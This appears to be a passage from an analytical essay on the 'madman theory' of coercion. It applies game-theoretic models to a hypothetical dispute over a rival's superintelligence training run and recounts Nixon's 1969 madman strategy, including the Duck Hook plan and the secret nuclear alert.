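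Military power is a serious alternative explanation. Hitler and Khrushchev, the two situational cases, had formidable armed forces, while Saddam and Qaddafi led countries far weaker than the United States. Washington was willing to accept the consequences of bombing Libya or invading Iraq, but not those of attacking the Soviet Union. McManus replies that weakness did not protect Saddam, because fear that he would grow stronger was itself a reason to attack. She adds that Washington would probably have tolerated a few provocations from Saddam or Qaddafi if it had not seen them as part of a pattern. Her reply is reasonable, but the four cases cannot separate the two explanations, because the dispositional leaders were also the weak ones.

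Another difference is that Hitler and Khrushchev made demands backed by threats, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi acted first and then tried to deter a response. McManus doubts that this explains why Saddam and Qaddafi failed. Acting first should have helped them, since it left the United States to decide whether to start a war.

McManus's classification is also open to dispute. Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, sorts leaders by how others think they reason, and leaves out what they want. He asks whether a leader seems to see the world accurately and seems competent to act on what they see. His "Fanatic" is a capable strategist with a warped picture of the world. He puts both Hitler and Khrushchev in this category, whereas McManus puts them in different columns. He also disagrees with her about the consequences, arguing that seeming irrational invites coercion because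 an opponent who thinks a leader is biased will expect information and argument to fail, and will turn to threats and force instead.

### Unusual beliefs and unusual preferences

McManus's typology has no obvious place for the Fanatic, who is ready to fight because of a belief. Her category of extreme preferences covers what a leader wants and what losses the leader will accept. Ellsberg's version was wider, since his consistent blackmailer acts on unusual "payoffs and expectations". McManus builds on the payoffs and says little about the expectations. She mentions delusions, but as a cause of dispositional failure to weigh consequences.

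The omission matters for AI. Suppose A's leader thinks there is a probability r that B's superintelligence would ruin A, a loss of H. Suppose also that a strike would certainly prevent this, at an expected cost of W from the war that might follow. The leader should strike if

rH > W.

Suppose H is 1,000 and W is 100. An ordinary leader who puts r at 0.02 holds back, because rH is 20, which is less than W. A leader who sincerely puts r at 0.50 strikes, because rH is 500. A leader who puts r at 0.02 but cares so little about war that W is only 10 also strikes, because 20 is more than 10. The second leader differs from the first only in a belief, while the third has extreme preferences. B has equally good reason to take the second and third leaders' threats seriously.

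The invasion of Iraq shows how beliefs about a rival can lead to war. Bush's officials thought that Saddam was developing weapons of mass destruction and that nobody could deter him from using them. Together, these beliefs could make an invasion look like the smaller risk, even to people who weren't especially eager for war.

A leader who fears a rival's superintelligence most closely fits McManus's category of situational extreme preferences if the fear is narrow. If the leader fears one training run, the reason for a strike disappears when B stops that run. If the leader thinks that any advanced AI in B's hands means ruin, B can expect further demands about its other data centers and then its chip factories. A leader who believes every alarming report might find another reason to attack. In both cases, B has reason to see the madness as dispositional, even though the leader weighs consequences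 carefully. If no evidence could change the leader's mind, B may conclude that the leader is deluded.

B's own opinions also affect this judgment. A government building superintelligence presumably thinks it can do so safely, so it may find the fear stranger than a neutral observer would, even if the fear is correct.

B cannot tell whether A's leader wants a war or is failing to think about one just by watching what the leader threatens or does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might learn people's goals from their behavior. They proved that any behavior fits any goal, given a suitable assumption about how the person plans. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts just like someone who pursues the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards. Preferring the simplest explanation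 does not remove the ambiguity, so B also has to make assumptions about how people reason.

Separating beliefs from preferences is difficult even when B assumes that the leader is rational. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed. She thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering, but money would mean more to her if he did, so her willingness to bet on his recovery reflects both her belief and her preferences. Tsakas proposes having her bet instead on a drug trial in which her husband has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She bets on which he received, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he does not. Once his health is fixed, she has no stake in which one he took, so these bets reveal what she believes.

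Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 40 percent. Her bets will then imply a 20 percent chance that he took the placebo if he recovers, and a 60 percent chance if he does not. These average to the known 50 percent only if she gives him a 25 percent chance of recovery overall. The chance that he both gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05. Dividing that by the 0.50 chance of getting the placebo gives 10 percent, her original belief about his chance of recovery on the placebo.

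No government can run that experiment on a foreign leader, but B can look for choices that reflect fear of AI rather than a taste for war. A leader who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence should also restrain A's own developers. One who lets them race ahead may fear only B's dominance, or may be pretending to fear superintelligence. A leader who dreads both superintelligence and war should offer major concessions for a halt that A can verify, while one who is less troubled by war has less reason to make concessions to avoid it. A leader who gives little weight to the harm of war in general should also be reckless in A's other disputes, such as those over borders and shipping. None of these signs is conclusive, but some of them, such as restraint of A's own AI companies, would require a major sacrifice to fake.

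The answer affects what B should do. If A's leader is acting on a belief, B might change it by letting inspectors see that the training run is smaller than A feared. Talking with A might also lead B's leaders to share some of the fear, and they would then lose less by stopping. Evidence about the run would do much less to restrain a leader who does not mind war. But if Campbell-Seremetis is right, a government that thinks its opponent is a fanatic stops arguing and responds with threats, even when evidence might have changed the opponent's mind.

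## Why a leader thought mad struggles to promise restraint

Inspectors might satisfy A that B had stopped its training run, but B would still have to trust A's leader not to attack afterwards. States struggle to make a promise of restraint credible because no court can force a government to keep it. A state has a commitment problem when it cannot bind itself to a promise it may later want to break. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces both preventive wars and preemptive attacks to commitment problems. For example, a country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise never to use its strength against a neighbor, so the neighbor may attack while it still can.

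Theorists of coercion have often assumed that a coercer's promise of restraint is credible. They reasoned that bombing would also harm A, so A would have no reason to bomb once B had stopped the training run. If A's leader seems indifferent to that harm, B loses this reason to believe the promise.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise to spare a compliant target less believable. Schelling met this problem at home, where his children defied him if they saw that he was "mad already". In the concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly says he has exposed the drawbacks of several ideas, including the madman theory. He thinks an imperfect promise can be enough, because conceding is always a gamble and a target will accept worse odds to escape a worse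 punishment.

### When a threat needs a promise

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, used a formal model to find out which disputes can end without a promise of restraint. They found that threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can win a better one within that range. Assurances of restraint are necessary only when war would break out without them, which happens when the two sides see too little value in a compromise or when power is shifting between them.

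Suppose A and B are disputing territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would suffer losses worth 10, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 60 to war. If B comes to believe that A's leader does not mind the losses, it will think A expects 50 from war and will have to offer at least that much. A then gets a better deal without either side promising anything. But if B believes that the leader enjoys war, and that this makes fighting worth another 15 to A, it will think A wants at least 65. B will never concede more than 60, so the two cannot reach a settlement.

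Stopping a training run could easily meet both of Kydd and McManus's conditions for needing an assurance. Half a training run may be worth little to B, and if B gives up the whole run, it loses power it might have used to resist A's next demand.

Leaders make promises believable by making them in public, because voters or colleagues will punish a leader who breaks one. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* questions whether this punishment is strong enough to reassure a foreign government. The doubt is greater if the leader seems mad, since someone who ignores the prospect of war may well ignore embarrassment at home too.

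### How much madness is too much

In the earlier worked example, B lost 20 by stopping and 100 in a strike, and it gave in if it thought A's leader more than about 20 percent likely to be mad. That result assumed that A would leave a compliant B alone. Suppose instead that a mad leader would strike with probability s even after B had stopped, though an ordinary leader never would. The strike would again cost B 100 in all, made up of the 20 it had already given up and another 80. B now complies when

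2 + 88m > 20 + 80ms.

If s is 0.5, m has to exceed 0.375, nearly twice the old threshold. If s is 0.875, B expects to lose 90 whether it stops or carries on, even when it is certain that the leader is mad. At that value of s or above, no reputation for madness is enough to make stopping the better choice for B.

B's fear of what will happen after it complies may also grow with the leader's reputation for madness. Years of outbursts suggest a leader who might attack anybody, where a single outburst would suggest only a bad temper. Setting s equal to m is a simple way to represent this and gives the following results.

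| Probability that A's leader is mad (m) | B's expected loss if it carries on | B's expected loss if it stops | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.8 | 20.8 | Carries on |
| 0.25 | 24.0 | 25.0 | Carries on |
| 0.30 | 28.4 | 27.2 | Stops |
| 0.55 | 50.4 | 44.2 | Stops |
| 0.80 | 72.4 | 71.2 | Stops |
| 0.90 | 81.2 | 84.8 | Carries on |

B complies only when m is between about 0.27 and 0.83. B's expected loss from defiance rises linearly with m, while the extra loss it expects after complying rises with the square of m, slowly at first and then quickly. B doubts the threat when m is below this range, and when m is above it, B believes the threat but expects a strike even if it complies.

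Even inside the range, A has little room for error. B gains most from stopping when m is 0.55, but that gain is only 6.2, compared with 30.4 if B could rely on A's promise. If B lost 30 rather than 20 by stopping, no value of m would make it comply. B would certainly refuse to give up a run worth three times as much as the installation, a loss of 75 on this scale.

The upper limit exists because s was assumed to rise with m. If B thought that A's leader was obsessed with this one run, s could stay near zero however strong the reputation became. But McManus argues in *Crazy like a Fox?* that a leader finds it hardest to promise peace when the reputation for madness is very strong, which supports the general shape. A's leader also cannot observe m, and so may keep strengthening a reputation that is already too strong.

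### What B can do instead

Suppose B can also spend 10 to spread its chips among hidden sites, so that it would lose 50 instead of 100 in a strike. If it does this and carries on, its expected loss is 10 plus half of what it would otherwise be, or 11 + 44m. When s equals m, this is always less than the expected loss from stopping. At m = 0.55, for instance, B expects to lose 35.2 by dispersing and 44.2 by stopping, so it disperses and finishes the run. If B could rely on A's promise, it would lose only 20 by stopping, so it would stop.

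Governments that expected punishment whatever they did have made several of these choices. Saddam Hussein decided in the 1990s that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions on Iraq. According to recordings that Pauly studied, Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. Iran took a middle course in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq. It cut back its nuclear weapons program without any assurance, moved the remaining work into projects it could more easily deny, and then tentatively sought a promise of safety. Fear alone led Iran to concede something, but much less than Washington wanted.

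The most dangerous response is to attack first, which Defense Priorities likens to a desperate grab for the gun. Pauly's example is Japan in 1941. The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil, and President Franklin Roosevelt restricted it to stop Japanese expansion. American officials deliberately left Japan unsure how far the restrictions would go. When Japan offered concessions in late August, Roosevelt added two conditions. In November, when Japan's ambassador was again ready to agree, American officials presented ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo did not depend on anything they did, and attacked in December. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical government. Japanese leaders also did not think Roosevelt was mad, so the episode bears on madness only indirectly, by showing what a target may do when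 it sees no safe way to comply. If A had nuclear weapons, B could hope to gain less from a first strike than Japan could, so B would be more likely to hide and arm.

### Wars against leaders thought bent on war

If deterrence and coercion both fail, a reputation for madness can also make the war harder to end. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) blames commitment problems for the worst wars. The median war between states in the past two centuries lasted about four months, but the tenth of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of all battle deaths.

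Some of these problems are situational, such as a declining state's fear of what a rising one will do later. Others are dispositional, meaning that leaders decide their opponent is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement when it is convenient. Weisiger stresses that ordinary hostility does not justify this conclusion, because even bitter enemies would do better to accept a settlement that reflects a war's likely outcome than to fight the war. The exceptions are opponents who enjoy fighting or are incurably overconfident, like the leader who wanted 65 in the territorial example. A government that thinks it faces such an opponent sees no point in an agreement, so it insists on unconditional surrender even when victory is uncertain and the war brings terrible losses.

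Weisiger finds only four wars since 1816 that fit this description: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, in which Paraguay probably lost more than half its population, the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, and the European and Pacific wars of 1939–45.

In each case, he argues, the attacker was trying to forestall a future threat from its victim. The victim knew it had no plans to pose that threat, so it took the stated reason for an excuse and concluded that the attacker simply wanted war. The Brazilians thought Francisco Solano López of Paraguay was a tyrant with unlimited ambition, although he was consistently willing to discuss peace through mediators. In the Crimean War, by contrast, the Russians understood that Britain wanted to keep them from controlling the straits out of the Black Sea, and remained open to negotiation.

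A strike on B's data center would also be an attack meant to prevent a future threat. If B's leaders did not intend to use their AI against A, they might make the same mistake as the Brazilians, especially if A's leader had spent years trying to look mad. A would then have trouble ending the war.

Four wars are a small sample, and Weisiger studies how wars end, so his evidence about threats is only indirect. In all four, one side could also hope to conquer the other, which two nuclear powers cannot reasonably expect to do. The distrust was sometimes justified. The British had good reason to refuse another agreement with Hitler because they had seen him break the promises he made at Munich. But Weisiger points out that historians have found no credible evidence of the German plan to invade the Americas that Roosevelt feared.

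### The record in North Korea and Iran

*The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) argues that madman tactics rarely, if ever, succeed. Sometimes the target does not notice the signal, as when American intelligence largely missed the missiles that Khrushchev moved close to Berlin to intimidate Washington. At other times the target notices the signal but has reason to doubt it, perhaps because allies are holding the leader back. In 1950, after President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, British prime minister Clement Attlee went to Washington and eventually got a promise of consultation before any nuclear strike.

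A target that believes the threat may still refuse to give in, because it expects that giving in won't bring peace. Seitz and Talmadge follow McManus's account of dispositional madness on this point. They add that a leader who never stops making demands is in fact highly predictable. They think a leader who tries to seem mad has to strike "an almost impossible balance" between being ignored and provoking escalation.

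Seitz and Talmadge's main evidence comes from Trump's first term. In 2017 he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and demanded that it give up its nuclear weapons. Over the next two years he held friendly summits with its leader, Kim Jong Un. Kim stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles for a time but kept his arsenal. Seitz and Talmadge believe he feared that concessions would bring larger demands when he was in a weaker position, though they admit that nobody can prove it. Public statements from Pyongyang fit their view. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, held up Libya's disarmament as a model. The vice foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, replied that North Korea had "paid a heavy price" for its strength to avoid following Libya.

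With Iran, the problem was a broken agreement. Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying, and demanded much wider concessions. Iran conceded nothing on its missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and it gradually abandoned the deal's limits on its nuclear work.

Neither case isolates the effect of seeming mad. Seitz and Talmadge acknowledge that North Korea was never likely to disarm. Any government that abandons a deal the other side is keeping will struggle to negotiate the next one, even if its leader seems sane. The Libyan precedent that worried North Korea was set under Barack Obama, who had no reputation for madness.

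Seitz and Talmadge also say both that Trump's threats to North Korea were implausible and that Kim feared an attack if he disarmed. These claims are compatible, because attacking North Korea would be much safer for the United States once Kim had given up his nuclear weapons. B would be in a better position than Kim, because it would still have its nuclear weapons after stopping a training run and could use them to punish an attack.

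### Whether anyone else can supply the promise

Defenders of the strategy can reply that B need not trust A's leader if something else limits what the leader can do once B complies. That limit might come from A's institutions, a third country, or a demand so narrow that everyone can see when B has met it.

Such arrangements have worked between enemies. Pauly counts 21 attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programs, 15 of which won at least a partial or temporary concession. In 2003 the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam frightened Qaddafi, but he asked for assurances rather than simply giving in. British and American negotiators excluded people who might derail the talks. They also showed the Libyans how much they already knew about the weapons program, so that confessing would not create a new reason to attack. For the 2015 deal with Iran, the Obama administration separated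 the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, so Iran could expect relief for meeting the nuclear demands alone.

Pauly also gives President Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba much of the credit for ending the 1962 missile crisis. He cites Soviet records suggesting that Khrushchev was ready to accept that promise even if American missiles stayed in Turkey, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view.

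A country can also build a reputation for leaving compliant opponents alone. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that this need not weaken its threats, and that the reputation can outlast a particular leader. Their historical example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and used treaties to persuade Germany's neighbors that it wanted nothing more.

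Outside guarantors have a weaker record. In 2023 the United States agreed to let Iran use $6 billion of frozen oil revenue in return for the release of five American detainees, and Qatar was to oversee the money. Before Iran had spent any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. If A is a great power, few countries could resist similar pressure.

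These successes involved coercers whose threats did not depend on seeming erratic. When a threat does depend on it, whatever restrains the leader if B complies may also restrain the leader if B refuses. In the version of the worked example in which s is 0.5, B complies if m exceeds 0.375. Suppose A's generals would block half of a mad leader's orders to strike, whether or not B had complied. The chance of a strike by a mad leader falls from 0.90 to 0.45 if B refuses, and from 0.50 to 0.25 if it complies. B now complies only if m exceeds 0.78, so the generals have made A's position worse. If they would block half the orders to strike when B complied but none when it refused, the threshold would fall to about 0.26.

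A's institutions would therefore have to restrain the leader only after B complied, and B would have to believe they could do so. Trump's officials did not manage this in 2017. Seitz and Talmadge think advisers weakened the president's threats, as when James Mattis, the defense secretary, said the American goal was "not war". The softer message did not reassure the North Koreans either. Pauly quotes an official who could not understand how two cabinet members could contradict their president so clearly.

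If B believes that the prospect of retaliation would not stop A's leader, it cannot count on its own nuclear weapons to protect it after it complies. A's threat gained its force from that belief. Pauly expects promises between equally strong states to be more believable, because each can punish the other for cheating, but that holds only if the prospect of punishment would deter A's leader.

A narrow demand helps most when B thinks the leader is obsessed with one training run, because stopping the run then removes the leader's reason to strike. If B thinks the leader might do anything, the wording of the demand hardly matters. Suppose the chance of a strike is r whether or not B complies. B then loses 100r by carrying on and 20 + 80r by stopping. Stopping is better only if r is greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability, so B has no reason to comply, however frightening the leader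 is.

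## How a leader tries to seem mad, and Nixon's attempt in 1969

B can judge the sanity of A's leader only by what the leader says and does. A leader who wants to seem mad therefore has to talk and act that way, but B knows that a sane leader might have reasons to do the same. Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, faced this difficulty in 1969, when they tried to persuade Moscow and Hanoi that the president might do anything to end the Vietnam War.

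### When an outburst is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds of madness after an act = odds before it × (chance that a mad leader would do it ÷ chance that a sane one would).

Statisticians call the term in brackets the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, B began with a 5 percent suspicion that the leader was mad (odds of 1 to 19) and gave in at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4). To raise B's suspicion that far, the leader has to do something that a madman would do nearly five times as often as a sane leader would. If sane leaders stage rages as often as madmen fly into them, the ratio is 1, and B learns nothing from a rage.

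The ratio can also fall below 1. An actor will arrange a rage just before a deadline, in front of the right ambassador, while real rages come at awkward times. If B thinks an actor is twice as likely as a madman to produce such a well-timed rage, it should lower its estimate that the leader is mad from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Repeating the performance does little to convince B, because a leader who has decided to act mad will keep it up, so a tenth rage is about as likely from an actor as from a madman. A leader who praises unpredictability in public, as Trump has, gives B another reason to expect a performance.

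Dangerous acts are harder to fake. Suppose a sane leader would gain G from a concession and thinks that a reckless act would win it with probability k. The act also brings a probability e of a war that would cost W. The leader will imitate a madman only if

kG > eW.

If G is 20, k is 0.25 and W is 1,000, a sane leader refuses any act with more than a 0.5 percent risk of war. An act with a 2 percent risk would therefore show that a leader did not mind war, provided B could see how dangerous the act was. A sane leader can produce this evidence only by actually running the risk.

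B may also trust information that A did not mean to reveal. If B's spies report that A's leader screams at his own generals in private, B has less reason to suspect an act. A message sent through a private channel can gain some of the same credibility, since a remark by the leader's old friend over dinner may sound like an indiscretion. Using a private channel also keeps the leader from looking unstable to voters. But a sane leader can arrange such a remark as easily as a mad one can, so B should discount it if it suspects that the leader sent the friend.

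### Haldeman's recollection

H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, made the phrase "madman theory" public in his 1978 memoir. *The "Madman" Rhetoric of Richard Nixon* (Scott, 2005) quotes the passage, in which Haldeman recalls Nixon telling him on a beach walk during the 1968 campaign, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." Nixon wanted someone to let the North Vietnamese know that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had "his hand on the nuclear button". He expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. In McManus's terms, this persona combined an obsession with a temper.

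Haldeman is still the only source for the exact words, which he was recalling ten years later, and Nixon denied ever using the term. Kimball writes in History News Network's *Nixon, Trump and the Strange Career of the Madman Theory* that the few scholars who first wrote about the story were skeptical. Some believed Nixon's denial, and others assumed that only a crazy president would try such a thing.

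The strategy itself is better documented, largely because of records published by the National Security Archive (2023), a research group at George Washington University. In a March 1969 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger argued that the Soviets should worry that Washington was losing patience and "may get out of control". In 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think the Americans might be crazy. The record of that conversation is better evidence than a memoir because an official wrote it at the time. Decades later, Kissinger denied in an interview that a madman theory had ever been in operation, according to the historian Jeremi Suri's *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*.

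Nixon believed he had seen such threats succeed. He was Dwight Eisenhower's vice president when the Korean War ended in 1953, and Eisenhower later said that a nuclear warning sent to China through the Indian prime minister had played a decisive part in ending it. State Department officials searched the files in 1965 and found no documents showing such a specific warning, and the National Security Archive considers other factors far more important to Mao Zedong's decisions. According to Kimball, Nixon also thought Khrushchev had unnerved Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis by seeming possibly insane. Kissinger had heard Daniel Ellsberg lecture at Harvard on the political uses of madness.

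### Threats to Hanoi and Moscow

Nixon wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South along with the Americans, and he thought the Soviet Union could make it agree. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reports that early in 1969 he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that Moscow supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons. So he was threatening one government partly to frighten another.

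The campaign began in April, when Nixon approved a Navy plan to create a "state of indecision" in Hanoi by pretending to prepare to mine North Vietnam's harbors. Ships carried mines to Subic Bay in the Philippines, and pilots from aircraft carriers practiced laying them. Hanoi did not become more accommodating, and the feint alarmed people in Washington, which Nixon had not wanted. In August, two investigators working for a Senate subcommittee came across a shipment of 1,000 mines, doubted the Navy's claim that the exercise was routine, and warned that the war might be about to widen.

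When Nixon's friend and adviser Leonard Garment was leaving for a Moscow film festival in July, Kissinger asked him to give the Soviets the impression that the president was "somewhat crazy". Garment wrote in his memoirs that he told Georgy Arbatov, an adviser to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, that Nixon was paranoid, "predictably unpredictable" and, when necessary, "a coldhearted butcher". Nobody knows what Arbatov made of this. Scott sees the private channel as a way for Nixon to seem wild to foreigners while still seeming steady to Americans.

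The same month, Nixon gave Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman with contacts in Hanoi, a spoken warning to deliver there that Nixon would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris peace talks had produced no solution by 1 November. In August he told Nicolae Ceausescu, the president of Romania, "I don't make idle threats", presumably expecting the Romanians to pass this on. On 27 September, Nixon telephoned Kissinger, by prior arrangement, during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the train "had just left the station". *The Madman Myth* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) reports that he also instructed Kissinger to shake his head and tell Dobrynin that the president was "out of control".

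Dobrynin, an experienced ambassador, had reasons to doubt all this. The conversation was well timed, and it came from a man whose job was to bargain with him. Kissinger had also told him in May that Nixon could accept any political system in South Vietnam after a "fairly reasonable interval". That offer may have made a settlement more attractive to Moscow, but a president willing to let South Vietnam fall after a delay seemed unlikely to risk nuclear war to save it.

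### Duck Hook

Nixon and Kissinger did consider carrying out their threat. In July naval officers drafted a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine the port of Haiphong and cut off North Vietnam's imports by sea. Kissinger's staff decided that mining would not be enough and added bombing of cities and industry. A mid-September paper included two nuclear options. One was a "clean" attack on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos, probably with small weapons that would produce little fallout. The other was an attack on two railroads from China.

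Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, asked what the government would do next if it set such a precedent, and what it would do if the attacks failed. In *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*, a review of Burr and Kimball's later book on the episode, Krepon (2015) writes that they found no evidence that Nixon or Kissinger seriously intended to use nuclear weapons. But the conventional attack was due to begin in early November.

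Nixon abandoned the planned attack in October, partly because of the antiwar movement. Organizers had called nationwide protests for 15 October and mid-November, before and after his deadline. On 29 September he told Kissinger by telephone that an attack between the two protests might produce "horrible results" at home, and asked whether they could strike before the first. Kissinger thought they could, but warned that an early attack would confuse the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them". He wanted to frighten Hanoi, but he also wanted it to see that the United States kept to its stated terms.

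Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, raised military objections to a similar plan by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. He warned that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days, kill many civilians and sink foreign ships, and that the plan risked a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Citing the CIA, he argued that a blockade would cause only temporary disruption, because North Vietnam could live on its reserves and overland imports.

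After these decisions Nixon had a deadline and no attack to back it. Under Bayes' rule, a target should also revise its beliefs when a leader does nothing. Suppose, using the same invented figures as earlier, that a target thinks there is a 25 percent chance it faces a madman. A madman would attack after an ignored deadline with probability 0.90, and an ordinary leader with probability 0.02. If the deadline passes without an attack, the target should lower its estimate that the leader is mad to about 3 percent. The size of that drop shows why Nixon wanted something to put in Duck Hook's place before 1 November.

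### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon chose a worldwide alert of American nuclear forces, which the Pentagon called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. He raised it with Laird on 6 October. The next day the Pentagon sent over a summary of an air defense exercise it had already approved. *Memorandum From the Senior Military Assistant, National Security Council Staff* lists the criteria that Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, then gave the Pentagon. The actions had to be unusual, significant and discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening. They also had to cost little, require no agreement from allies, leave essential missions intact and have a minimal chance of public exposure.

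The alert began on 13 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) ordered the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, to halt training flights and put as many aircraft as possible back on alert. Other commands kept radio silence, sent more missile submarines to sea and moved warships into the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. On 20 October the destroyer *Orleck* shadowed the *Svirsk*, a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong, and used a small drone helicopter to film its crew as they noticed the pursuit.

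The most dramatic part was Giant Lance, in which B-52 bombers flew with nuclear weapons on board from 27 to 30 October. Suri describes 18 of them racing toward the eastern border of the Soviet Union, and Sechser and Fuhrmann write that they turned back just before reaching Soviet airspace. But the order that Burr and Kimball published told the armed bombers to circle over eastern Alaska, not far from an American air base, which would have looked much less like the start of an attack. The order is better evidence of what the Air Force told its crews to do, although it doesn't show exactly where they flew.

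Strategic Air Command was not told the purpose of the alert, according to its own historian, though some officers guessed that it concerned Vietnam. Krepon thinks General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, soon learned the reason. But on 6 November, a week after the alert ended, Wheeler wrote to Laird that its success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown". The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes the letter, in which Wheeler suggested that he and Laird should know the goals of any such operation.

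Secrecy inside the government also distorted the signal. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri argue in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that commanders resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously when it suited their own organizations. The alert was therefore only "loosely coupled" to what Nixon wanted. Two of the five approved measures, shadowing Soviet ships and dispersing armed aircraft to other bases, stalled at first over their cost and wider implications. A Soviet analyst trying to judge the president's state of mind from the alert would have seen partly the preferences of admirals and generals.

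The operation was dangerous because the Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, a worldwide exercise in which commanders rehearsed nuclear war. A defense intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons just as they saw real forces going on alert, which "could cause a hazardous situation". Laird reduced High Heels to an exercise for officials around Washington. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) concludes that the alert produced "the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous.

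The alert was dangerous, but in ways that did little to make Nixon seem mad. A mishap with an armed bomber or a misread message would have been an accident, and these risks could impress the Soviets only if they knew about them. Wherever the planners saw a danger, they reduced it. They rejected extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory for fear of incidents, and left the formal alert level unchanged. When reporters began asking about the halted flights, Kissinger wanted to delay even a bland reply to avoid getting "the peaceniks worked up". A cautious president would insist on most of Haig's criteria, while a reckless one would ignore them. If the Soviets could see the alert, they could also see this caution, which was evidence that Nixon was sane.

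Kissinger had modest hopes. In a note to Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, State Department historians describe two telephone calls he made on 20 October that apparently concerned the alert. He told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that there was a 30 percent chance of success. Less than an hour and a half later, he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that the chance was 10 percent, and added, "It has no business succeeding, but it may."

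### What Moscow and Hanoi noticed

On the day of those calls, Laird's staff prepared questions for him to raise with the Joint Chiefs about whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese were picking up the tests and what effect the tests were having. The questions appear in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

American intelligence could not say confidently whether the Soviets were reacting to the alert. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests*, a memorandum of 27 October 1969, found only one Soviet activity that seemed clearly related to it, and even that might have been a response to something else. The Soviets also knew about the High Heels exercise, another exercise was under way in the Aegean, and there were crises in Lebanon and Somalia. For example, two Soviet missile ships had turned around in the Red Sea on 21 October, but the CIA thought they were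 probably reacting in part to three American warships off Somalia, where there had just been a coup. The memorandum found no general alert in the Soviet Union, no "acute concern", and no mention of the American alert in the Soviet press or in diplomacy.

The CIA finished this memorandum on the day the armed flights began, so it could not have measured their effect. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Reactions to US Operations*, from the next day, assumed that Soviet analysts had just had a first look at film from a satellite that came down on 25 October. That film might have shown bombers parked on the ground, but it was too early to show Giant Lance. Censors have blacked out much of both reports.

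There is little evidence from the Soviet side. The National Security Archive has found no sign in Soviet officials' memoirs that they knew of the alert. The Soviet navy noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and Krepon writes that Moscow saw what the White House was trying to do and chose a low-key response. But Burr and Kimball had no access to archives in Russia, China or Vietnam, so the Soviets may have observed separate pieces of the alert without connecting them to Vietnam.

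Nixon may have had some success with Dobrynin. In a cable to Moscow, the ambassador reported on Nixon's "growing emotionalism and lack of balance" over Vietnam, which Sechser and Fuhrmann count as a partial success for the strategy. But Krepon writes that Dobrynin thought the messages he received during the alert were a bluff. These accounts are compatible, because in the earlier model the credibility of a threat depends on both m, the chance that the leader is mad, and y, the chance that a mad leader would attack. Dobrynin could have thought Nixon more unbalanced than before without thinking him likely to start a nuclear war.

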